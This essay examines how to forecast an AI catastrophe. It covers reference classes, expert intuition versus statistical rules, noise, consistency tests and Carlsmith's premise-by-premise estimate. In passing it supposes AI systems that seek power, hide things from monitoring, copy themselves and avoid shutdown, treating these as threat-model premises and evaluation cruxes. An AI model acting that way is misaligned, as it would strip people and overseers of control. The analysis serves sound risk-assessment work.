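None of the simple rules helps in forecasting an AI catastrophe, because none has a record on such events. A trend line needs past values. The no-change rule puts the risk at zero, and would appear correct every year until a catastrophe happened. A bot can produce a number, but its record comes from questions about things like car deliveries. In the tournament, there was no sign that people's accuracy on short-range questions was related to their views on extinction, and nobody has shown that a bot's record is more informative.

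Waiting a few years will do little to fill the gap. The median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. If one forecaster said 1%, another said 0.08%, and no catastrophe occurred by 2030, their Brier scores on that question would differ by only about 0.0001.

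## Single cases and cases without precedent

A common defence of expert intuition about AI is that statistics can't apply to an event that will happen at most once. People who say this may mean that every case is unique, so we can't learn about this one by counting others, or that there are no relevant cases to count. Psychologists and doctors gave good answers to the uniqueness argument decades ago. The lack of relevant cases is a real obstacle to forecasting an AI catastrophe, but it is as much a problem for expert judgement as for statistical formulas.

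### Whether a frequency applies to one person

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that each case is unique and that psychological causation is "always personal and never actuarial", in a passage from Meehl's book that Recht reproduces. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, Allport thought it a mistake to conclude that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. He reasoned that the boy will either offend again or not, and that someone who knew all the causes in his case could say which.

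When doctors made the same complaint, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied in 1952 that if each patient is unique, "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well as the statistical". A doctor chooses a treatment because of what she has seen happen to earlier patients, however few. If those patients differ too much from the new one for statistics to be useful, her experience with them can't guide her either. Dawes and colleagues noticed that even experts who claim to judge a person by pure intuition defend themselves by citing their experience with similar people.

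Allport was right that the 80% describes a group, but a forecaster who doesn't know all the causes still has to make a prediction about the boy. Grove and Meehl give an example in which the frequency is plainly the right guide. A mad dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette once and lets him choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one loaded with a single live round and the other with five. Even though he will never play again, a prisoner who wants to live would choose the revolver with one round.

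The example also answers Allport's point about causes. Once the cylinder has stopped, a round either is or isn't under the hammer, so the result is already certain in Allport's sense. The prisoner should still take the revolver with one round, because he can't see which chamber is in line.

He does know how many rounds each revolver holds, though, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such knowledge. Lohn (2026), who thinks there is little empirical evidence to base such forecasts on, describes a person who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and studying those three sides more closely won't narrow that range.

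### Why the frequency wins when there is one

In its general form, Recht's argument about average scores has four steps and shows what must be true before anyone can use a frequency.

1. Write x for everything on record about a case, and sort the cases into groups that have the same x.
2. Give every member of a group the same prediction, p, since their records are identical.
3. Let q be the share of the group in which the outcome happens. The group's average score is then q times the score that p earns when the outcome happens, plus (1 − q) times the score it earns when the outcome doesn't.
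4. Choose the p that gives the best average. It depends only on q and on the scoring rule, so no other fact about the group's members can improve it.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the average works out as

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q). The other term is zero only if she predicts q. For Allport's delinquents, q is 0.8. Giving each of them an 80% chance of reoffending scores 0.16, and saying that all of them certainly will scores 0.20. Suppose someone took Allport's remark about certainty literally, picked 80 of every 100 boys at random, and said he was certain that those 80 would reoffend and the other 20 wouldn't. He would score about 0.32, twice as bad as the clerk who wrote down 80% each time.

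Allport's view is a special case in the mathematics. The groups get smaller as x includes more detail. With enough detail, each boy is alone in his group and q is either 0 or 1, as Allport said, but nobody can know which until the boy has either reoffended or not.

The same difficulty affects larger groups, because q is the share among the cases the forecaster is predicting. She will know it only afterwards, so she has to estimate it from earlier cases. Recht says statistical rules are superior "almost by definition", but that applies only to the ideal rule, which uses the true q. The accuracy of a real table depends on how closely the new cases match the old ones.

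### Applying the argument to an AI catastrophe

The derivation assumes that the question has few possible answers, that someone has recorded the facts of each case in a form a rule can use, that the forecaster's average score is what counts, and that the future resembles the past. The question "Will advanced AI cause a catastrophe?" can, with some work, meet the first assumption, but it does not easily meet the other three.

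Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a yes-or-no question once somebody says what counts as a catastrophe and by when. People often leave both vague. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that estimates may differ because they concern different circumstances or assume different things about safeguards and recovery. Some definitions would also be impossible to score. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 forum post, considers the "permanent loss of humanity's potential". Short of extinction, nobody could confirm that the loss was permanent, because humanity might recover later.

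*Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can list all the harms AI might do, because many have not yet been imagined. That is a serious problem for an analyst who adds up the probabilities of separate scenarios. It matters less for a question such as whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, since an unimagined disaster on that scale would still count as a yes. But a question this clear leaves out some outcomes people fear, such as a world in which everyone survives but AI systems hold all the power.

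Many facts about AI systems are on record, including test scores, activity logs and safety plans. But Burgess could build his parole score only because he also knew which men had gone back to crime. No outcomes are known for any system far more capable than today's, so nobody can say which of the recorded facts are useful cues. There is also no agreed theory to use instead. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, people who analyse these risks dispute both how a catastrophe would unfold and the numbers to put into a model of it.

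An average score needs many outcomes, but the question of whether AI will cause human extinction will have at most one, and nobody would be left to record an extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster's record on other rare events can't fill the gap, because no realistic record would reveal that someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same except that he never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion questions for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

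That number is so large mostly because the two people answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides a tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. That is still a lot of questions, but an organisation could collect them over time.

Narayanan and Kapoor object, more convincingly, that skill at one kind of forecast may not extend to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, people would be right to ignore the record. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities at least let people track who is consistently right about AI progress. That is true, but in the 2022 tournament there was no sign that short-range accuracy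 was associated with any particular view of extinction risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the future's resemblance to the past as a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents it uses, which is good enough to run a business. Political upheavals are harder to predict, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI much harder still. Recht says that when outcomes are completely different from past experience, "both the clinician and the actuary are stuck".

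### Which past cases to count

Few people believe that AI is completely unlike anything in the past, and those who want a frequency can look for a reference class, a set of past cases that they treat as similar enough to supply one. But any event belongs to many such sets, and different sets give different frequencies. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class, in a 1949 passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes.

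Grove and Meehl show that the problem of choosing a reference class arises even with the best data, using Meehl's own chance of dying within a year as an example. An actuary starts with the death rate for white men aged 75. Meehl's damaged heart valve raises the figure. It falls again because he wasn't overweight, walked five miles a day and had given up smoking, then rises because he had a thickened heart muscle. Each figure is a correct frequency for some group of men, and "there are as many probabilities as there are reference classes".

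Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that still has enough cases to give a stable figure. Grove and Meehl found this unsatisfactory because stability increases gradually with the number of cases, so there is no threshold at which a class becomes large enough. Narrowing a class also quickly leaves few people in it, since ten yes-or-no facts divide a population into 1,024 groups. Insurers can still choose useful classes because they can check which ones have predicted deaths well.

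*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that no event has one true probability. Probabilities are predictions people make with a model, so different models can properly give different probabilities for the same event, and the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem". This may be right as philosophy, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two models of AI risk when there are no past catastrophes to test them against.

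In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) made the most systematic attempt to find reference classes for superhuman AI. He collected several sets of past cases and worked out what each would imply about the chance that such a system causes human extinction within 50 years. Each class's figure is a weighted average of several estimates.

| Past cases | Implied chance of extinction |
|---|---|
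| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% |
| Harm done by AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening when they were new | 3.9% |
| Species living when a much more capable species appeared | 6.7% |

The highest figure is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff got answers from one in 10,000 to one in six when he combined and interpreted the classes in different ways.

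Some of the individual figures are also fragile. The one for displaced species draws on large animals that died out soon after humans arrived, island birds wiped out by invasive mammals, and projections of how many mammal species humans will drive extinct. The separate estimates range from 0 to 67%. Freitas-Groff's 6.7% is their weighted arithmetic mean. The geometric mean, which is less affected by a few high values, is 0.5%.

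The figure for inventions depends heavily on a starting assumption. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the raw frequency is zero, but a short run of harmless inventions can't establish that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard correction that in effect adds one imaginary case to the record, half of it an extinction. After n harmless inventions, the estimated risk of the next one is 0.5/(n + 1), which is 6.25% after seven inventions and 0.6% after 81. The result therefore also depends on whether someone counts nuclear weapons as one threatening invention or several, and on which inventions they think once looked threatening.

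Scott Alexander's blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) gives an example with an even wider gap. One person can say that none of the hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, so the rate is about 0%. Another can say that a more intelligent species has succeeded one of humanity's ancestors about a dozen times, and the older species has disappeared each time, so the rate is about 100%. Alexander didn't believe either number. He used this exchange, which forum users call "reference class tennis", to show that people need a reason for preferring one base rate to another. The second count is especially weak evidence of danger because it treats a species that gradually evolved into its successor as having disappeared.

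Critics of AI risk arguments often count failed predictions of doom. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor reviews a century of them. Between the wars, politicians expected bombers to wipe out European civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear explosions, then lethal fallout, then nuclear winter, along with overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and a planet too hot to live on. None of these has ended civilisation. Landau-Taylor thinks people have an appetite for such stories and that most lose interest in one after 20 or 30 years.

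Eight failures are less reassuring than they seem. If the predictions had been independent and each had a 30% chance of coming true, all eight would still have failed about 6% of the time. Several of them also didn't clearly fail. Nuclear winter was predicted to follow a large nuclear war, which hasn't happened. Landau-Taylor himself says that wealthy countries dealt with pollution by developing filters and treatment plants and then requiring industry to use them. Because people took that problem seriously and fixed it, the failed prediction is a poor reason to ignore the next warning.

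*Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post on this argument, also objects that humanity can go extinct only once, so anyone alive to count predictions of extinction will find that all of them have failed, however dangerous the past was. The objection is sound for extinction but weaker for the collapse of civilisation, because there would be survivors to record that a prediction had come true.

Landau-Taylor concedes that people should judge each prediction by its own reasoning, apart from the trend. His history is therefore a reason to check alarming arguments carefully, since they attract an audience even when they have gaps, but it doesn't show how likely an AI catastrophe is.

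Choosing a reference class usually means taking a side on the question the class was supposed to settle. Someone who compares AI to a new species has accepted much of the worried researcher's theory, in which a capable system pursues goals of its own and competes with people for resources. Someone who compares it to the printing press has accepted the engineer's view that AI is a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that none of the usual classes bears on whether people can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it, which are the main things in dispute.

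Freitas-Groff offers his reference classes as a starting point for discussion, and they are somewhat useful for that because they show which comparison a person must be relying on to reach a very high or very low number. A funder would learn more from asking the researcher why she thinks a new species is the right comparison, and the engineer why he thinks an invention is, than from their percentages.

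### No contest, but no win for intuition

No formula has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so nobody can hold the kind of contest that Meehl described. When practitioners told Grove and Meehl that no formula existed for their work, the two agreed that people can't use a formula they don't have.

The lack of an actuarial table for AI risk is no reason to trust expert judgment instead. The studies since 1954 judged experts by whether their predictions were correct, and the worried researcher has no correct predictions to show on this subject. Hill's reply to the doctors applies to her too. If advanced AI is unlike anything that has happened before, her experience is as irrelevant as a table would be. If it resembles something she has seen, she should be able to say what, and other people can then examine the resemblance.

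An AI researcher might answer that she relies on theory rather than past cases, and good theory can support forecasts of unprecedented events. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to estimate how often a far larger one will occur. But astronomers can write their theory down, and others can check it against the small impacts. If the researcher had a theory like that about AI, others could assess it as an argument without having to trust her intuition.

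All of this applies equally to people who feel sure that AI is safe. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, that catastrophe is only one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead. Alexander, replying to Cowen, called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He asked readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, where nobody would know what it was going to do and that uncertainty would not be comforting.

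Counting disaster as one of a hundred possible outcomes gives it a one percent chance only if all hundred are equally likely, and nobody has shown that they are. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, and a person could make an attack seem as unlikely as they liked by inventing more possibilities. Cowen's own examples, fire and the printing press, are also a reference class, so he was forecasting from past cases while denying that anyone could.

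Alexander's alternative has a similar flaw. He wrote that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But a person could be totally uncertain about whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will create a utopia, and whether it will do neither. At most one of these can be true, so they can't all have a probability of 50%.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that waiting for evidence may not bring the two sides together, because both expect years without disaster for now and the same news can push people apart. If a new model finds many security flaws in software, one person sees evidence that capabilities are advancing faster than control, while another sees a warning that will lead governments to regulate in time. The post also applies its argument to confident forecasts of utopia.

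It goes too far in concluding that even a thousand safe years would leave people's starting beliefs unchanged. A claim that the risk is 5% in every year can be tested by waiting, because if it were true there would be only a 36% chance of 20 safe years in a row and an 8% chance of 50. Waiting doesn't test the claim that the danger begins at some level of capability nobody has reached. People who hold that view and people who reject it could both make their positions easier to test by saying what they expect to see before that level is reached.

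A regulator still has to decide in the meantime. Grove and Meehl observed that doing nothing is also a choice, and that anyone who makes it relies on some expectation of what will follow. A regulator who lets a project go ahead because the researcher's intuition has no track record may be relying on the engineer's intuition, which has no track record either.

### One decision, many possible judgments

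Although an AI catastrophe could happen only once, people can judge its probability repeatedly. This difference matters for a claim in *Noise*, by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who define noise as unwanted variation between judgments of the same thing. They write that "a singular decision is a recurrent decision that happens only once" (quoted in LSE's *Book Review*, 2022), which implies that what psychologists have learned from repeated decisions applies to unique ones too.

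Their evidence comes from decisions that people make repeatedly. In one study, summarised by Readingraphics, an insurance company gave the same five cases to different underwriters. The typical difference between two underwriters' prices was 55%. For the same client, one might quote $9,500 and another $16,700. The client saw only one quotation and could not know that another underwriter would have given a very different one.

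A regulator who asks one researcher about one safety plan is in the client's position. The answer might have been different on another day or from another researcher, and having only one plan to judge doesn't remove that variation. To that extent the claim in *Noise* is convincing, though it extends a finding about underwriters to a setting where nobody has done the same experiment.

Kahneman says in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* that noise can be identified only in statistics. A single judgment provides none, but the regulator can get them by asking several people the same question separately. Narayanan and Kapoor report, for example, that in the 2022 tournament a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

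Not all of that spread is noise. Two underwriters pricing the same client should agree, but two researchers may differ because they have considered different arguments, and that kind of disagreement is worth keeping. But for a regulator who consults only one researcher, the practical effect is the same as noise, because the answer depends heavily on whom she asks.

The comparison with recurrent decisions doesn't extend to checking who is right. An insurer can wait for the claims to come in and find out which underwriters charged too little. Collecting more opinions about AI shows how much people disagree, but not whether the 12% or the 0.25% is closer to the truth. *Noise* is right about measuring disagreement, but it doesn't help measure accuracy here because the event can't be repeated.

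### Which of the psychologists' findings still apply

The finding that formulas predict better than experts doesn't carry over to AI catastrophes, because there is no formula to compare the experts with. The findings that people are inconsistent and overconfident do carry over, because they describe the person making the judgment, who brings the same mind to an unprecedented question as to an ordinary one.

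Inconsistency makes even a single forecast less accurate on average. Suppose a researcher would put the chance of catastrophe at 5% on half of days and 15% on the other half, for no good reason, and a funder asks her once. If no catastrophe happens, her Brier score will be 0.0025 or 0.0225, an average of 0.0125, while a steady forecast of 10% would score 0.0100. If a catastrophe happens, her average is 0.8125, against 0.8100 for the steady forecast. The steady forecast is better by 0.0025 in both cases, so the funder can know that consistency helps on average without knowing whether a catastrophe will happen.

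The gain from consistency is tiny compared with what is at stake in getting the answer roughly right. If the researcher's theory of AI is wrong, applying it consistently will make her consistently wrong. Consistency helped Goldberg's psychologists partly because their judgments already had some validity, and nobody can show that forecasts of an AI catastrophe do.

Psychologists measure overconfidence over many answers, so a single forecast can't be overconfident in their sense. But it can still belong to a relevant reference class, such as the many confident judgments made by people who have had little feedback. If a researcher tells a funder she is 95% sure of catastrophe, and an engineer says he is 95% sure there won't be one, those past judgments are a reason to believe that both are too sure.

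With an ordinary forecast, the funder could correct for overconfidence by moving the number part of the way towards the base rate. A counsellor who is certain that a student will fail should usually be less certain if nine in ten similar students pass. For AI, the base rate ranges from 0.005% to 6.7%, depending on which reference class the funder chooses from Freitas-Groff's collection. He still has good reason to distrust the researcher's and the engineer's certainty and to consider a wider range of possibilities than either of them does, but not to replace their numbers with a particular one of his own.

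## Ways to test an intuition before the outcome is known

A funder can find some kinds of error in a researcher's judgment before any catastrophe happens. If the researcher says in March that a safety plan has a 90% chance of failing, then says 40% in May without having learned anything relevant in between, her answers depend partly on something other than the plan. Several checks like this one work without outcomes, but each can rule out only certain kinds of error.

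### Rating the same plan twice

The easiest check requires one expert to judge a set of cases twice. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) describes the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, which is based on the idea that an expert should judge different cases differently and the same case similarly. The index divides the variance of her judgments between different cases by the variance between her repeated judgments of the same case.

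Suppose the funder gives the researcher four safety proposals and asks for the percentage chance that each would fail. Some weeks later he gives her the same four in a new order, with the names changed and the text reworded so that she won't recognise them. A colleague of hers also gives estimates for both sets.

| Proposal | Researcher's two ratings | Colleague's two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 80 | 60, 40 |
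| B | 60, 70 | 75, 55 |
| C | 40, 50 | 35, 55 |
| D | 30, 20 | 30, 50 |

The researcher's index takes three steps to calculate:

1. Her average ratings for the proposals are 85, 65, 45 and 25, and her overall average is 55. The squared distances from 55 add up to 2,000. Double this, because each average comes from two ratings, and divide by three, which is one less than the number of proposals. The variance between proposals is 1,333.
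2. Each of her eight ratings is 5 points from the average for its proposal, so the squared distances add up to 200. Divide by four, the number of pairs. The variance between repeats is 50.
3. Divide 1,333 by 50 to get a CWS of about 27.

Her colleague's figures are 233 and 200, which give a CWS of 1.2. A person who answered at random would typically score about 1, but with only four proposals he would score above 6.6 about one time in twenty.

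The funder can learn more from the colleague's low score than from the researcher's high one. When everyone rates each case twice, the correlation between a single rating and the truth can't exceed the square root of (CWS − 1)/(CWS + 1). That limit is about 0.28 for the colleague and 0.96 for the researcher. These estimates are rough because there are so few proposals, but they show that the colleague's ratings can't be very accurate, while the researcher's could be anywhere from useless to very accurate.

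She could be consistent and completely wrong. Her CWS would be exactly the same if she had subtracted every rating from 100, and so called the worst plans the safest. It would also be the same if she had made every rating 15 points lower, so the index can't help the funder choose between a researcher who thinks most plans will fail and an engineer who thinks most will work. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can get a high score. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars and human behaviour.

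Weiss and colleagues tested how closely CWS follows accuracy on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental addition and multiplication under time pressure, answering every problem twice. Their ranking by CWS correlated 0.46 with their ranking by accuracy. Twelve experienced golfers each putted 42 balls towards a target, and the correlation was 0.68, although CWS used only the distance each ball travelled, not the target's location.

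The index did respectably for a measure that ignores the right answers, but the tasks suited it. Every golfer knew what he was aiming at, so much of the difference between good and bad golfers was in how reliably they could hit it. Experts on AI disagree about what the right answer is. Goldberg's psychologists faced a problem more like that one, and the most consistent psychologists were no more accurate than the rest.

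Disguising the repeated cases matters too, because otherwise a funder may end up measuring the researcher's memory. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups had similar CWS scores. The qualified pilots distinguished most between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent. A second study, with qualified pilots only, added a task that made it harder to remember earlier answers. This time the more experienced pilots scored higher.

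### What is left after the formula

With more proposals, the funder can also build a model that predicts the researcher's ratings, as Goldberg did with his psychologists, and subtract its predictions from her actual ratings. Any unstated skill she has will be in the differences, along with her day-to-day inconsistency. He can separate the two by comparing the differences from her two sessions, and then comparing them with another expert's.

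Suppose the variance of her ratings is 100 and the formula accounts for 64 of it, leaving 36. If her remainders from the two sessions have a correlation of 0.5, 18 of the 36 is noise and the other 18 reflects something she responds to both times. Now suppose a second researcher, about equally consistent, rates the same proposals without talking to her. If the two researchers' remainders have a correlation of 0.3, they share about 11 of the 18, and the other 7 belongs to her alone.

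This substitutes for the lens model's C, which nobody can calculate without outcomes. If the parts of the two people's judgments that the formula doesn't explain are correlated, that is good evidence that both see something in the proposals that isn't on his list. He can interview them to find out what it is and add it to the formula.

But two people can share a mistake, especially if they trained together or read the same blogs. The 7 that belong to the researcher alone are even harder to interpret. If she has the rare talent that Yudkowsky describes, it would show up there because most other experts lack it, but a private prejudice would show up there too and look identical.

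The check also takes a lot of work. Dawes advised using 15 or 20 cases for each cue, so a formula with six cues would need about 100 proposals. That advice was about predicting outcomes, and a person's ratings are usually easier to predict, so fewer might be enough. There may still be too few real safety plans, in which case the funder would have to write realistic variations on them.

### Leaving the overall impression until last

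The funder can also change how the researcher reaches her judgment, which may both improve it and show where it comes from. Kahneman changed how interviewers assessed recruits in the Israeli army in 1956, after seeing how badly their overall impressions predicted which recruits would do well. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, describes the interview he designed. The interviewer gave each recruit separate scores for sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what people then called "masculine pride".

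A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old impressions had, as Meehl would have expected. But an interviewer's intuitive prediction was also useful if made after the six scores, and the scores and intuition together predicted best. This result is more favorable to intuition than those of most studies since 1954. The interviewers had to consider six different things before forming an overall view, so they were no longer relying on a first impression.

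Kahneman and his co-authors, the management professors Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, turned this into a procedure for business decisions, which they call the mediating assessments protocol. A company that is thinking of buying a competitor would follow it like this:

- Before looking at the evidence, the managers list a handful of things that matter, such as likely savings, hidden liabilities and the quality of the other company's management.
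- People rate each of these on its own evidence, without being influenced by each other or by the ratings for the rest.
- The board goes through the ratings one at a time. Nobody gives an opinion on the whole deal until all the ratings are on display.

Kahneman said in an interview published by the NZ Herald that one of the protocol's main purposes is "basically to delay intuition". The exception is a deal-breaker, such as evidence of accounting fraud, which ends the discussion at once. Like the professor's broken leg, it is a single fact decisive enough to override the usual procedure.

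There is little direct evidence for the protocol. Dozens of studies show that structured job interviews predict better than unstructured ones, and Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony argue that the same errors affect strategic decisions. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol told them it saved time and had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. But people who have just redesigned their own process may well believe this even if it isn't true, and Kahneman and his colleagues write that quantitative effects "will take years to assess".

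Their advice against fixed weights is also open to question. They want to allow for one factor affecting another, and they say executives reject weights because weights make decisions mechanical. But unit weights did better than most of the experts in Dawes's table, and the army got its best predictions by combining the plain average with the intuition. A funder could also combine the two, and record both the average and the intuition.

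For a safety plan, his list might cover whether the monitoring would catch a system that was hiding something, whether a single trick could defeat several safeguards, and how fast somebody could shut the system down. The researcher rates each item and only then gives her overall forecast. If she rates every item satisfactory and still thinks the plan will almost certainly fail, she and the funder know that her reason isn't on the list, and she can try to name it. The army could confirm that its six scores were the right ones by seeing how the recruits performed, but nobody can do that for a list about advanced AI.

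### Multiplying the steps of an argument

An expert can go further and write her forecast as an argument, with a probability for each step. The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It is about AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, science or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how power would help carry them out. Carlsmith divided the claim that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

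Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, gave his own off-the-cuff numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that would seek power against people's wishes, but look attractive to use, are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't | 40% | 90% |
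| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares's answer is about 13 times Carlsmith's. The third and fifth premises together account for a factor of 5.3, and the other four for a factor of 2.5. A funder who heard only "5%" and "69%" would not know what to ask next. With the table, the funder can ask both men how hard it is to build a system that doesn't seek power, and whether people could stop a disaster that had already cost a trillion dollars.

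Other people can also examine one premise without accepting the rest. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is organised around claims adapted from Carlsmith's premises, including that capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones and that they will seek power to achieve them.

Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on his numbers. Low and high estimates for the premises produced overall risk estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. In a note added in May 2022, he put the risk at more than 10%. He also said that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

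#### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this way of estimating the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is an article from August 2015 in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. When Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

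Yudkowsky says that people who reason like this make up to three mistakes. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They are also reluctant to assign extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

A simple calculation shows how much the first mistake can distort a forecast. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of passing each stage. Before the race, his chance of passing any single stage is 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is 11%, seven times Silver's figure, because a candidate who passes the first few is probably strong. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two is 72%, very close to the markets'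 estimate.

Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith. A person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every premise will give each a probability near 50%, so six premises produce about 1.5% and three produce 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that the format had led to it. Soares's own answer also varied with the format. It was 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

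Carlsmith's numbers fit this suspicion less well. He also tried three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If the number of steps had determined his answer, using fewer steps should have raised it a lot. However, he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent, so this isn't an independent test.

Defenders of the method point out that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct arithmetic, and any error is in the numbers. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance of reviving frozen people Yudkowsky had called an "egregious example", replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and knew of only one likely route. He wanted to see how the method had performed in practice before anyone called it a fallacy. The request is fair because Yudkowsky chose Silver's forecast after it had gone wrong. Another reader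 quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who remembered the top forecasters using the method all the time. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article about the objection, calls the fallacy "purported" and says that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to go a certain way. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument at its natural steps and making any hidden factor that affects several steps a premise. In the example above, that factor is whether Trump is a strong candidate. Carlsmith also conceded that he had been thinking about raising the probability of his fifth premise, because if people have let AI do a trillion dollars of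 damage, they may be losing control anyway.

Soares's most useful suggestion was to write the opposite conclusion as a chain of conditions too. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of disaster. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three. Yudkowsky similarly objects that arguments for low risk overlook some routes to disaster.

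The funder can turn this into a test by asking the researcher, on different days, for a chain of steps that leads to catastrophe and one that leads to safety. If the first chain gives a 70% chance of catastrophe and the second a 60% chance of safety, her estimates are inconsistent and she has to find out why. If the two add up to 100%, her estimates are consistent, and the funder has a list of premises to take to the engineer.

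### Questions that will soon have answers

These checks compare the researcher's beliefs only with her own thinking and her colleagues'. To compare them with facts, the funder can start by asking her questions whose answers he already knows. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method of this kind, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, used 49 studies to test whether differences in experts' performance are only luck. They shuffled the experts' answers at random many times and found that the real differences were much larger than those produced by chance.

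So test questions can show which experts are better on the subject the questions cover. The funder could ask the researcher to predict the results of unpublished experiments on current AI systems. The funder would still have to decide how relevant the researcher's accuracy is to predicting a catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's project with worried experts and sceptics also tried to find out which near-term questions bear on that. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading, arguing and forecasting together. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried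 participant 31.

The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion explained little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

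The participants also looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds) that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The worried group would be reassured if AI advanced for years without showing these abilities. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

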